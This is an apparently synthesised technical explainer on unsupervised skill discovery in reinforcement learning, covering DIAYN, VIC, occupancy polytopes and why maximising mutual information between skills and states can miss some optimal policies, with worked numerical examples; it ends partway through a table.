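# Which optimal policies unsupervised skill discovery can and cannot recover

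## How does an agent learn skills without a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Unsupervised skill discovery methods train the agent before anyone has specified the reward, so that it learns a set of behaviours, called skills. When the agent is later given a task, it can use one of these skills, combine several, or start further learning from one. On simulated robots, the skills include running, hopping, backflips and falling face first.

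*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives two practical reasons for learning skills without a reward, as its method, DIAYN (named after the title), does. Some tasks give a reward only at a goal that an untrained agent almost never reaches, so the agent has nothing to learn from. In others, running a simulator is nearly free, but a person has to spend time judging each reward.

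Many skill discovery methods train an agent so that an observer who sees only the states it visits can tell which skill it is running. The mutual information between skills and states measures how well the observer can do this. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) calls methods that maximise it mutual information skill learning (MISL), and shows that in general they do not find every behaviour that is optimal for some reward.

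### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition rule p(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. A reward function r(s) assigns a number to each state. (If rewards also depend on actions, the state can be defined to include the last action.) Here, a downstream task is a reward function that the agent receives after pretraining, in the same environment.

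The return adds up the rewards along the way and gives later ones less weight:

G = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A policy is optimal for a reward if no other policy has a higher expected return.

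For rewards of the form r(s), the expected return depends on the policy only through its state occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends in each state. This makes pretraining without a reward conceivable, because a method can control which states the skills visit before the rewards of those states are known.

### Measuring whether skills differ

The information theory is easiest to follow in a small example. An agent in a corridor chooses between a left door and a right door. It ends up in the room it chose with probability 0.9 and in the other room with probability 0.1, and then stays there.

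Entropy measures uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats using natural logarithms, or one bit using base 2. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.325 nats.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence from the 90–10 coin to the fair coin is 0.368 nats, but in the other direction it is 0.511 nats. Because the two values differ, the divergence is not a distance in the usual sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

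Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another. For a skill code Z and a visited state S it is

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

where H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the code that remains, on average, once one has seen the state. Suppose that z is 1 or 2 with equal probability, that skill 1 always aims for the left room, and that skill 2 always aims for the right. Before looking, an observer has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the code. After seeing which room the agent is in, 0.325 remain. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats.

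The same quantity is also an average divergence:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) KL(p(s|z)‖p(s))

Here p(s|z) is the distribution of states under skill z, and p(s) is the mixture over all skills. In the two-room world, each skill's 90–10 split diverges by 0.368 nats from the even split the two skills produce together, so the sum has the same value as before. DIAYN's algorithm comes from the entropy formula, while the geometric results about missing policies come from the divergence formula. In the divergence formula, skills are points, and maximisation moves them away from their average.

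### DIAYN step by step

DIAYN uses two neural networks. The policy π(a|s, z) takes the skill code as an extra input next to the state, so a single network holds all the skills. The discriminator q(z|s) takes a state and returns a probability for each code. Training repeats this loop:

1. The agent draws a code z from a fixed uniform distribution p(z), for example over 50 codes, and keeps it for the whole episode.
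2. It acts according to π(a|s, z).
3. The discriminator trains on the visited states to predict z. This is ordinary classification, because the training program knows which code it drew.
4. Each visited state pays the policy a pseudo-reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z), and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more of it.

Learning starts from small chance differences between skills. Suppose that in the two-room world skill 1 initially picks the left door 60% of the time and skill 2 picks it 40% of the time. Skill 1 then lands in the left room 58% of the time and skill 2 42% of the time, so given the left room, a well-trained discriminator assigns skill 1 a probability of 0.58. Under skill 1, the pseudo-reward is log(0.58/0.5) = 0.148 for the left room and −0.174 for the right. Because the doors are unreliable, aiming left yields 0.116 on average and aiming right yields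 −0.142. Skill 1 therefore shifts left, and skill 2 shifts right by the same arithmetic. The discriminator becomes more confident, which widens the gap in rewards, and the process continues until each skill always picks its own door. The average pseudo-reward is then 0.368, which equals the mutual information and is the highest value possible given the noise in the doors.

The policy and the discriminator are both trained to increase the same quantity, so training is a cooperative game. Eysenbach and colleagues consider this an advantage over adversarial methods, in which two networks have opposing objectives and training tends to be unstable.

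Subtracting log p(z) matters when episodes can end early, even though the term is constant under a uniform prior. In the standard hopper benchmark, for example, a fall ends the episode. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so without this subtraction every extra step would lower the agent's total reward and the best plan would be to fall over at once. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that subtracting log p(z) keeps the reward non-negative as long as the discriminator beats chance. That is true on average but not in every state. In the two-room world, a fully trained skill 1 still receives −1.61 the one time in ten it lands in the wrong room.

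Why does this loop maximise mutual information? The quantity one would like to use is p(z|s), the true probability of each code given a state, and computing it would mean summing over everything that every skill might do. The discriminator stands in for it. Starting from the entropy formula, and taking averages E over codes and the states they lead to:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|s)]

= H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] + E[KL(p(z|s)‖q(z|s))]

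≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)]

= E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative, and the last line is the average pseudo-reward. David Barber and Felix Agakov introduced the bound. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had already used it to train agents, with the agent's actions in place of the skill code. The bound is tight when q equals the true posterior, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes. In the two-room world with trained skills, a discriminator that always assigns probability 0.5 to each code gives a bound of 0. Assigning 0.7 to the right code gives 0.252, the correct 0.9 gives 0.368, and an overconfident 0.99 gives only 0.224. Training the discriminator closes the gap between the bound and the mutual information, and training the policy raises the bound.

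The gap also affects exploration. The discriminator has no data from states the agent has never visited, so it may well predict the wrong code there, which makes the pseudo-reward low where exploration would be useful. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes this as a penalty on unseen states that discourages the agent from exploring.

### What the entropy bonus does

Mutual information is easy to maximize, even with a perfect discriminator. With N equally likely codes it cannot exceed log N, and a set of skills reaches that limit if no two of them share a state. On a large grid, two skills that each stand still on a different square score log 2, the same as two skills that each roam over a separate half. *COLLIE* (2026) repeats the common complaint that the objective does not encourage exploration and can produce static behaviours. For this reason, some methods, including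 METRA, replace mutual information with a measure based on distances between states.

DIAYN's own remedy is a bonus for acting randomly. Its full objective is

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S)

The term H(A|S) is the randomness of the actions when one pools all the skills together. The term −I(A;Z|S) penalises skills for differing in their actions in the same state. The paper's example is a robot arm gripping a cup: if the cup does not move, nobody watching can see how hard the arm squeezes, and a difference in grip should not count as a difference in skill. Since I(A;Z|S) equals H(A|S) − H(A|S, Z), the pooled term cancels and the objective becomes

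H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S, Z)

Each skill should therefore act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. Random actions make a skill drift, so unless it stays well away from neighbouring skills, it will enter states where the discriminator confuses it with them.

The bonus for randomness needs a small weight. If we count only the choice of door and the room it leads to in the two-room world, skills that always take their own door score 0.368 for mutual information and 0 for randomness. Skills that choose a door at random score 0 for mutual information and 0.693 for randomness, so at full weight they score higher and no distinct skills remain. Eysenbach and colleagues multiplied the bonus by α = 0.1, which reduces the random skills' score to 0.069, below the 0.368 for skills that always take their own door. The weight had a similar effect in their trials with a point moving inside a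 box. With a small α, the skills travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unvisited. A larger α spread them over more states, and raising it further made them hard to tell apart.

The bonus also affects where the borders between skills fall. Eysenbach and colleagues worked this out for two skills on an N by N grid. Giving each skill half the grid maximises the mutual information, and with the bonus added at full weight this division still comes within log 4/(2N) of the best possible score. The shortfall arises along the border, where a skill cannot act quite at random because it must avoid crossing. A shorter border reduces the shortfall, so dividing the world at bottlenecks such as doorways scores higher.

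### Fixed and learned priors

Two years before DIAYN, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra introduced a similar method, VIC, in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016). A skill in VIC is an "option", a policy with a rule for stopping. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) fits both methods into one template: sample a code, act on it, train a decoder to recover the code, and update the policy. The methods differ in which states the decoder receives. VIC gives its reward, again log q − log p, only for the state in which the option ends, whereas DIAYN gives a reward for every state along the way, so the policy has more to learn from.

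The larger difference is that VIC also trains the prior p(z). When an option earns a high pseudo-reward, VIC makes the agent draw it more often. Gregor and colleagues motivate this with three options, one of which always leads to a state s₁ while the other two always lead to s₂. Drawing all three equally often gives a mutual information of 0.637 nats between option and final state. Drawing the first option with probability 1/2, and one of the other two otherwise, raises it to 0.693. The learned prior thus keeps duplicate options from making their shared final state more likely. Gregor and colleagues say that one can also keep the prior fixed, and they did so in their first experiment, with 30 options on a noisy grid.

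Eysenbach and colleagues considered the learned prior a mistake. The more recognisable skills run more often, only skills that run get any training, and the rest wither. They named this the Matthew effect, after the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the rich getting richer. In their derivation the best p(z), for given policies, is proportional to the exponential of the discriminator's average log-probability for z, so a skill that the discriminator recognises with probability 0.8 runs four times as often as one that it recognises with probability 0.2. To measure the damage they took exp(H(Z)), the effective number of skills, which is 50 when 50 skills are equally likely. With a learned prior it fell about tenfold. (Their "VIC" here was DIAYN's own code with a learned prior added, so the result concerns the prior and not the rest of Gregor's algorithm.)

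Whether that collapse is a fault depends on the objective. The 2021 analysis by Eysenbach and colleagues maximises mutual information over the prior as well as the policies, so a policy may receive a probability of zero. A shrinking set of skills can then be the correct solution, though bad luck early in training probably also played a part in DIAYN's experiment. Fixing the prior does not fully prevent this. With enough codes, several can produce the same behaviour, and the resulting mixture of behaviours can come close to the one a learned prior would give. A fixed prior does guarantee that every code continues to receive training.

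In practice, most agents that people train have a fixed prior, although the theory of what these methods can find mostly concerns a free one. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) still describes a fixed prior, with one draw per episode, as the typical set-up, and Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, draw z uniformly from a sphere. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, applied the same approach to language models. They put one of N equally likely strategy numbers in the prompt and rewarded answers specific to that number. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of several attempts was right rose by about 3% for two models and fell for a third.

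### What the skills are for

Gregor and colleagues hoped an agent could gain something like universal knowledge of what it can control, which would be useful for many different tasks. In a modest test, they let an agent practise in a grid of four rooms, then placed a reward at one spot and continued training on the sum of the old pseudo-reward and the new reward, with the new reward weighted 30 times as heavily. Agents that had practised learned to collect the reward significantly faster than agents that had not. The test used a second version of VIC, in which actions replace the option codes, because the version with explicit options had failed to train when it used neural networks instead of simple linear functions.

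"Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN) proposes several uses for its learned skills. People could choose among them instead of writing reward functions, a robot could imitate an expert by finding the skill most likely to have produced the expert's states, and artists could use the skills to animate characters. These proposals rest on the hypothesis that skills become useful by covering the set of possible behaviours as fully as they can.

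Once a reward arrives, there are three main ways to use the skills. The least demanding is selection, in which the agent tries each skill and keeps the one with the highest return. With 50 skills, this takes 50 trials and no learning. Eysenbach and colleagues thought selection was often enough. Zheng and colleagues test a variant in which the agent infers the right skill from a goal, without trying any.

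Composition uses more than one skill. A controller can learn to choose a new skill at fixed intervals. In the DIAYN experiments, it chose every 10 steps for a simulated cheetah jumping hurdles and every 100 for a four-legged "ant" walking between waypoints. Alternatively, the agent can combine the skills' estimates of how much reward each action will bring.

A skill can also be trained further, with its network as the starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning on the new reward. The cheetah, hopper and ant all learned faster when training started from the best DIAYN skill than when it started from random weights. The comparison did not count the training needed to learn the skills, on the assumption that it is free or that many later tasks share it.

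Skills can work for one of these uses and fail for another. Most of the ant's skills walked in arcs and none walked in a straight line, so selecting a skill could not solve the standard task of running forwards, but further training from the best skill still beat training from scratch. One benchmark cannot show how general this result is. For which rewards is the best skill already optimal? When it is not, can switching between skills make up the difference? If the task calls for a policy unlike any of the skills, how much must further training change the starting skill? The answers depend on which policies can be optimal for some reward.

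## Which policies are optimal for some reward?

Every policy is trivially optimal for some reward, because all policies are optimal when the reward is the same in every state. It is more useful to ask which policies can be the only optimal way to behave, because a set of skills that lacks one of them will be suboptimal on some task. To answer this, we describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state.

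### State occupancy

Let Pₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t when it follows a policy π. The state occupancy of π is

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) [P₀(s) + γ P₁(s) + γ² P₂(s) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes ρ(s) sum to 1 over all states. If the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, ρ(s) is the probability that it ends in s.

For example, suppose an agent starts on the left of two squares and at each step can stay or cross to the other, with γ = 0.5. If it always stays, its occupancy is (1, 0). If it crosses at once and then stays on the right, only the first step counts towards the left square, so its occupancy is (0.5, 0.5).

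The expected reward at step t is the sum of Pₜ(s) r(s) over all states. Multiplying by γᵗ, adding up the steps and swapping the order of the two sums gives

(1 − γ) E[G] = Σ ρ(s) r(s) = ρ · r

The left side is the normalised return. The right side is a dot product of two vectors with one entry per state, so we can draw each policy as a point and each reward as an arrow. The optimal policies for a reward are the points furthest in the direction of its arrow. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state doesn't change which policies are optimal, because occupancies sum to 1 and all returns change by the same amount.

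### Which occupancies are achievable?

The environment rules out many occupancies. On the two squares, for instance, no policy can spend less than half of its discounted time on the left. The constraints are easiest to write for the state-action occupancy x(s, a) = ρ(s) π(a|s), the discounted share of time in which the agent is in s and takes action a. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ p(s|s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

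where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and the second sum runs over all pairs of a previous state s′ and action a′. The left side is the total time in s. The agent is in s either because it started there, which the first term on the right counts, or because it has just arrived from some s′, which the second term counts. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, derive these flow equations by separating the first step from the rest of the sum.

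There are no other constraints except that x cannot be negative. Given any x that satisfies them, we can read off a policy:

π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

In states where the total is zero, the policy can choose any action. For a fixed policy, the flow equations have exactly one solution, so the policy's state-action occupancy must be the x we started from.

The equations are linear, so if two occupancies satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two. An agent can produce the average by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode, following policy 1 with probability λ and policy 2 otherwise. This agent has to remember the toss. As Eysenbach and colleagues explain in their 2021 analysis, a Markov policy, which looks only at the current state, achieves the same occupancy without any memory:

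π(a|s) = λ(s) π₁(a|s) + (1 − λ(s)) π₂(a|s)

λ(s) = λ ρ₁(s) / (λ ρ₁(s) + (1 − λ) ρ₂(s))

The weight λ(s) comes from Bayes' rule. It is the probability that an agent is following policy 1 for the episode, given that it is in state s at a time step sampled with discounted weights.

On the two squares, suppose policy 1 always stays on the left, policy 2 crosses at once and remains on the right, and the coin is fair. The average occupancy is (0.75, 0.25). An agent on the left is following policy 1 with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the Markov policy stays on the left with probability 2/3 and crosses with probability 1/3. An agent on the right can only be following policy 2, so the Markov policy stays there. This policy's occupancy of the left square is 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.75, which matches the average. Tossing the fair coin again at every step on the left would instead give 0.5/(1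 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67, because the agent would get a new chance to leave each time.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that a Markov policy can match the occupancy of any policy, including one that uses its whole history. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) credits the result for discounted problems to earlier work by Borkar. Policies with the same occupancy can still produce different trajectories. The agent with one coin toss per episode either crosses at the first step or never does, while the Markov agent may stay for three steps and then cross. No reward of the kind considered here distinguishes the two, because expected return depends only on occupancy.

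The state-action occupancies form a polytope, the general form of a polygon, because they are a bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Summing them over actions gives the state occupancies. Since summing is linear, these also form a polytope, called the occupancy polytope, which contains exactly the state occupancies that some policy can achieve. On the two squares, it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The polytope shape depends on the assumption that a policy can set its action probabilities freely in each state. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a neural network too limited to do so could leave holes in the polytope or even split it into separate regions.

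### Why the vertices matter

A vertex is a corner of the polytope, a point that is not a weighted average of other points in it.

The first is that every reward has an optimal policy at a vertex. Take an optimal occupancy ρ* for the reward r. Like every point of a polytope, it is a weighted average of vertices v₁, v₂, and so on, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1. Its return is therefore the same average of the vertices' returns:

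ρ* · r = Σ wᵢ (vᵢ · r)

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one of these vertices has a return as high as that of ρ*. Since ρ* is optimal, that vertex is optimal too.

The second fact is that every vertex is the unique optimum for some reward. The proof constructs the reward:

1. Take a vertex v, and let K be the set of all weighted averages of the other vertices. Since v is a corner, it lies outside K.
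2. Let q be the point of K nearest to v, and set the reward to r = v − q, an arrow from q to v.
3. No point k of K lies further along this arrow than q. If one did, moving from q a little way towards k would bring us closer to v, and q would not be the nearest point.
4. The vertex v does lie further along the arrow than q, because v · r − q · r is the squared length of r, which is positive. So v has a higher return than every other vertex.
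5. Any other point of the polytope is a weighted average that includes some vertex other than v, so its return is also lower than that of v.

Eysenbach and colleagues state a weaker form of this fact, in which each vertex is optimal for some reward but need not be the only optimum. The stronger form matters for skill discovery because it implies that if no skill occupies a given vertex, then for some reward every skill, and every random mixture of skills, earns less than the best possible return.

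### Ties and deterministic policies

If two vertices are both optimal, every point on the line segment between them has the same return and is also optimal. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) divides the space of rewards into regions, one for each occupancy that can be optimal. It proves that a reward in the interior of a region has a single optimal occupancy, so ties occur only on the boundaries, and a small random change to the reward will almost always break them.

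A policy that chooses actions at random is never the only optimal policy for a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) characterises which sets of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward. Each state has a set of best actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if it uses only those actions. A reward that makes it optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability therefore also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

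Every vertex therefore corresponds to at least one deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. For each vertex, some reward has that vertex as its unique optimum. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the one for this reward must be at the vertex.

The converse fails because some deterministic policies do not lie at a vertex. Suppose the agent on the two squares crosses at every step. Its occupancy is (2/3, 1/3), which lies between the ends of the segment, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). If the left square has the higher reward, it is better to stay there, and if the right square does, it is better to cross once and stay. If the rewards are equal, all policies tie. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the same kind of alternation as an example of behaviour that is never uniquely optimal, and they exclude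 such behaviour from their analysis of what optimal policies tend to do. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that searching over all deterministic policies can be wasteful.

Several deterministic policies can also share one vertex. An agent that always stays on the left never uses its rule for the right square, so changing that rule doesn't change its occupancy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that no reward can favour one policy over another if they differ only in a state that neither reaches. So the unique optimum at a vertex is an occupancy, which more than one policy may have.

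### Rewards on actions

The argument against crossing at every step holds only when the reward depends solely on which square the agent is in. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for each crossing, alternating earns that reward at every step and is the only optimal policy.

Rewards on state-action pairs have their own polytope, the set of occupancies x(s, a). *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* proves that its vertices are exactly the state-action occupancies of deterministic policies. Suppose one of these occupancies were an average of two others. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so x(s, a) is zero for all other actions, and an average of two non-negative numbers is zero only if both are. The policies behind the two others would therefore take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three occupancies would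 be the same. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives the corresponding result for long-run average costs by counting constraints. With n states and m actions, x has nm entries. A deterministic policy sets n(m − 1) of them to zero, and the n independent flow equations determine the rest.

Summing over actions projects this polytope onto the one for states, and vertices can disappear, as the alternating policy's does. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) describes a similar projection for tasks whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as distance covered or energy used. The achievable feature totals again form a polytope, and deterministic policies achieve its vertices. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) plots an example for a three-by-three grid with two features.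 From one square, the achievable totals form a polygon with only five vertices, each optimal for a different reward.

Adding the last action to the state lets rewards defined on states also depend on actions. It also adds dimensions to the polytope, and policies that were not at a vertex before may be at one afterwards. Whether a set of skills covers all the vertices therefore depends on what we include in the state.

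### The vertex discovery problem

A deterministic policy picks one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so there are |A|^|S| such policies. Every vertex of the occupancy polytope corresponds to at least one of them, so the polytope has at most |A|^|S| vertices. With four actions and ten states, this bound is 1,048,576.

The true number is often lower, because policies share vertices or lie at none. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) counts the vertices for state-action occupancies in tasks of fixed length. In these tasks, each deterministic policy has its own vertex if every state has a positive probability of being visited, and the number of vertices can drop when some states are unreachable. But Eysenbach and colleagues also give an example in which every deterministic policy has its own vertex in the state polytope, so the upper bound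 cannot be lowered in general.

They then pose the vertex discovery problem, which is to find the smallest set of policies that includes at least one policy at every vertex, in an environment without a reward. For any reward defined on states, one policy in this set would be optimal, so an agent could solve the task just by choosing the right policy. In 2021 they knew of no tractable algorithm that solves the problem exactly, and they treated MISL as an efficient approximation.

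Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, showed that vertex discovery is equivalent to a problem in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several scores to balance. The aim there is to find a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighting of the scores. If we treat the time spent in each state as a separate score, the weights are the reward. Their algorithm solves vertex discovery in principle, but the number of weightings it has to consider grows exponentially with the number of states. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a later method that finds vertices by repeatedly maximising a different measure of distance between skills. With either method, a complete solution must contain one policy for each vertex of the polytope, even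 if there are a million.

### The three-room example

A small environment is enough to show how a vertex can be missed. The agent makes one decision, at the start, between actions A, B and C. Chance then takes it to one of three rooms, where it stays for good:

| Action | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

The agent spends the first step, which has a discounted share of 1 − γ, at the start and all later steps in its room. Each action's occupancy is therefore 1 − γ on the start and, on each room, γ times the number in the table. With γ = 0.9, action C gives 0.1 on the start, 0.315 on each of rooms 1 and 2, and 0.27 on room 3.

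A policy can also choose its action at random. Since there is only one decision, choosing the three actions with probabilities a, b and c gives the average of their occupancies, weighted by those probabilities. The points A, B and C do not lie on a line, because every mixture of A and B reaches room 3 with probability 0.1, while C reaches it with probability 0.3. The polytope is therefore a triangle with corners A, B and C.

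If the reward is 1 in room 3 and 0 everywhere else, the normalised return is 0.3γ for C and 0.1γ for A, B and any mixture of the two. C is the unique optimum, and an agent that has learned only A and B gets a third of the best return, however it chooses between them.

The construction in the proof above gives the same reward. By symmetry, the point nearest to C on the line between A and B is the midpoint, with room probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Without the factor γ, the arrow from the midpoint to C is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Adding 0.1 to the reward in every room doesn't change how policies compare, and gives (0, 0, 0.3), a reward in room 3 alone.

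C can also be optimal when another room has a reward. Suppose the reward is 1 in room 1, 0 in room 2 and r in room 3. A is the only optimal policy when r is below 2.25, and C is the only one when r is above 2.25. When r is exactly 2.25, A, C and every mixture of them have a normalised return of 1.025γ.

The environment has four states. If the three actions remain available in the rooms but have no effect there, there can be at most 3⁴ = 81 vertices, and the polytope for state-action pairs has all 81. The polytope for states has three, each shared by 27 deterministic policies that differ only in the actions they choose inside the rooms. An agent needs three skills to solve the vertex discovery problem here, one for each action at the start.

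The triangle's angles are about 26 degrees at A and B and about 127 degrees at C. The angle at C is wide because C's room probabilities are fairly close to those from tossing a coin to choose between A and B.

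## Which of these policies does maximising mutual information find?

Solving the vertex discovery problem requires a set of skills with a policy at every vertex of the occupancy polytope. Mutual information skill learning places skills only at vertices, but in general it misses some of them. The 2021 analysis by Eysenbach and colleagues shows this with a simplified model of training, which replaces the neural network and the prior over codes with a single distribution p(z) over all the policies the environment allows. Training chooses this distribution and gives nearly every policy zero probability. The skills are the few policies with nonzero probability.

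Write ρ_z for the occupancy of skill z, and m for the average occupancy Σ p(z) ρ_z. The objective is the divergence formula from before:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(z) KL(ρ_z‖m)

A policy far from the average adds more to this sum than one close to it. But the average also depends on p(z), so giving a distant policy more probability moves the average towards that policy.

### Why skills sit at vertices

For a fixed m, the KL divergence is strictly convex in its first argument. If u and v are different occupancies and λ is between 0 and 1, then

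KL(λu + (1 − λ)v‖m) < λ KL(u‖m) + (1 − λ) KL(v‖m)

A blend of two occupancies is therefore closer to m than the two are on average. Suppose some skill is not at a vertex. Its occupancy is a weighted average of vertices, so we can replace the skill with those vertices and divide its probability among them in the same proportions. The average occupancy m doesn't change, but by strict convexity the sum of divergences goes up. A set of skills that includes a policy not at a vertex therefore can't be optimal.

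In the three-room example, suppose one skill takes action A 90% of the time and B otherwise, and a second, equally likely skill does the reverse. We leave out the first step, which every policy spends at the start, because including it would only multiply each divergence by γ. The skills' room probabilities are then (0.73, 0.17, 0.1) and (0.17, 0.73, 0.1), and the mutual information is 0.188 nats. If we replace them with two equally likely skills, one that always takes A and one that always takes B, the average is still (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), but the mutual information rises to 0.310 nats.

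Eysenbach and colleagues prove this result in one sentence by moving probability from the inner point to a vertex. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that this step depends on strict convexity, which the original proof does not mention. Every vertex is the unique optimum for some reward, so every skill that exact maximisation finds is the best policy for some downstream task.

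### Equal distances and the smallest ball

Which vertices get a skill? Take any set of skills with mutual information I, and add a new policy with occupancy w and a small probability ε, scaling down the others to make room. The mutual information changes by

ε [KL(w‖m) − I] + terms of order ε²

Adding the policy therefore helps if w is further than I from the average occupancy, m. At the optimum no such policy can exist, so no achievable occupancy is further than I from m. Since I is the average divergence from m of the skills in use, and none of them exceeds it, each must be at a divergence of exactly I. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the same condition from the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems.

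Call this common divergence R. All occupancies within R of m form a "ball", in the sense of KL divergence, that contains the whole polytope. It is also the smallest such ball. To see this, measure the skills from some other centre q instead of m. Expanding the logarithms gives

Σ p(z) KL(ρ_z‖q) = I + KL(m‖q)

The left side is an average, so at least one skill is as far from q as the right side. At the optimum I = R, and KL(m‖q) is positive unless q = m, so a ball around any other centre would need a radius larger than R. This proves that

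max I(S;Z) = min over q of max over w of KL(w‖q)

where the maximum on the left is over p(z) and w ranges over the polytope. The result is a classical one in information theory, and Eysenbach and colleagues take it from a textbook. They compare it to a facility location problem, such as siting a fire station so that the furthest house is as near as possible. Only the furthest houses affect where the station goes. (The central position of m is also the reason to consider it as a starting point for further training.)

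In communication theory, the same maximum is the capacity of a channel. The sender picks a skill, the receiver sees one state that the skill visited, and the capacity is the most information, on average, that the state can carry about the choice. A good sender avoids skills that the receiver would easily confuse with a mixture of the others. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the capacity from a given starting state its potential empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent could have over its future from there. They give a full proof for this setting that every optimal skill lies at an extreme point (for a polytope, a vertex) and on the surface of the smallest ball, without assuming anything about how the vertices are arranged.

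The centre is unique, so every optimal set of skills has the same average occupancy and the same ball. This gives an exact criterion. A vertex v with

KL(v‖m) < R

lies strictly inside the ball and has a probability of zero in every optimal solution, however many skills the agent may learn. Yang and colleagues state this as a limitation of the objective. A vertex on the surface can receive a skill, but it may not need one.

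### The vertex that drops out

In the three-room example, A and B at one half each give the average (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The divergence of A from it is

0.8 log(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.45) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = 0.310

and B has the same value by symmetry. For C it is

0.7 log(0.35/0.45) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) = 0.154

A and B are equally far from the average, and C is closer. This satisfies the optimality conditions, so the smallest ball has its centre at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and a radius of 0.310, and C lies well inside it. Exact maximisation therefore learns A and B and gives C zero probability, even though C is the only optimal policy when the reward is in room 3. With the first step included and γ = 0.9, the divergence is 0.279 for A and B and 0.138 for C, so C still gets zero probability.

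Similarly, in ordinary geometry, the smallest circle around an obtuse triangle has the longest side as its diameter, and the obtuse corner lies inside the circle. The triangle's angle at C is 127 degrees.

The agent would learn C only if C reached room 3 more than about four times as often as A and B do. Suppose C reaches room 3 with probability x and divides the rest equally between rooms 1 and 2. Its divergence from the average of A and B passes 0.310, the threshold for learning it, when x is about 0.40. An ordinary circle would put the threshold at an x of about 0.50, but KL divergence depends on ratios, so it gives more weight to a change in a rarely visited room. Above the threshold, C's probability in the best distribution rises gradually from zero. At x = 0.5 it is about 14%, and the mutual information is 0.323 nats, only slightly more than the 0.310 that A and B reach without C.

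The result would be different if A and B never reached room 3. A policy that visits a state no skill visits is infinitely far from the average, so the optimal skills must together visit every state the agent can reach. The missed policies visit certain states more often, or in different proportions, than any skill does.

Even so, the probability that a vertex receives can be tiny. Suppose A reaches rooms 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, B does the reverse, and C reaches room 3 with probability 0.05 and each of the other rooms with probability 0.475. The best probability for C is now positive, but only about 1 in 4,000. An agent with 50 equally likely codes would do better to assign all of them to A and B.

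Yang and colleagues work through a similar case with three states and three actions, in which the next state depends only on the action:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Divergence from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.253 |
| a₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.253 |
| a₃ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.105 |

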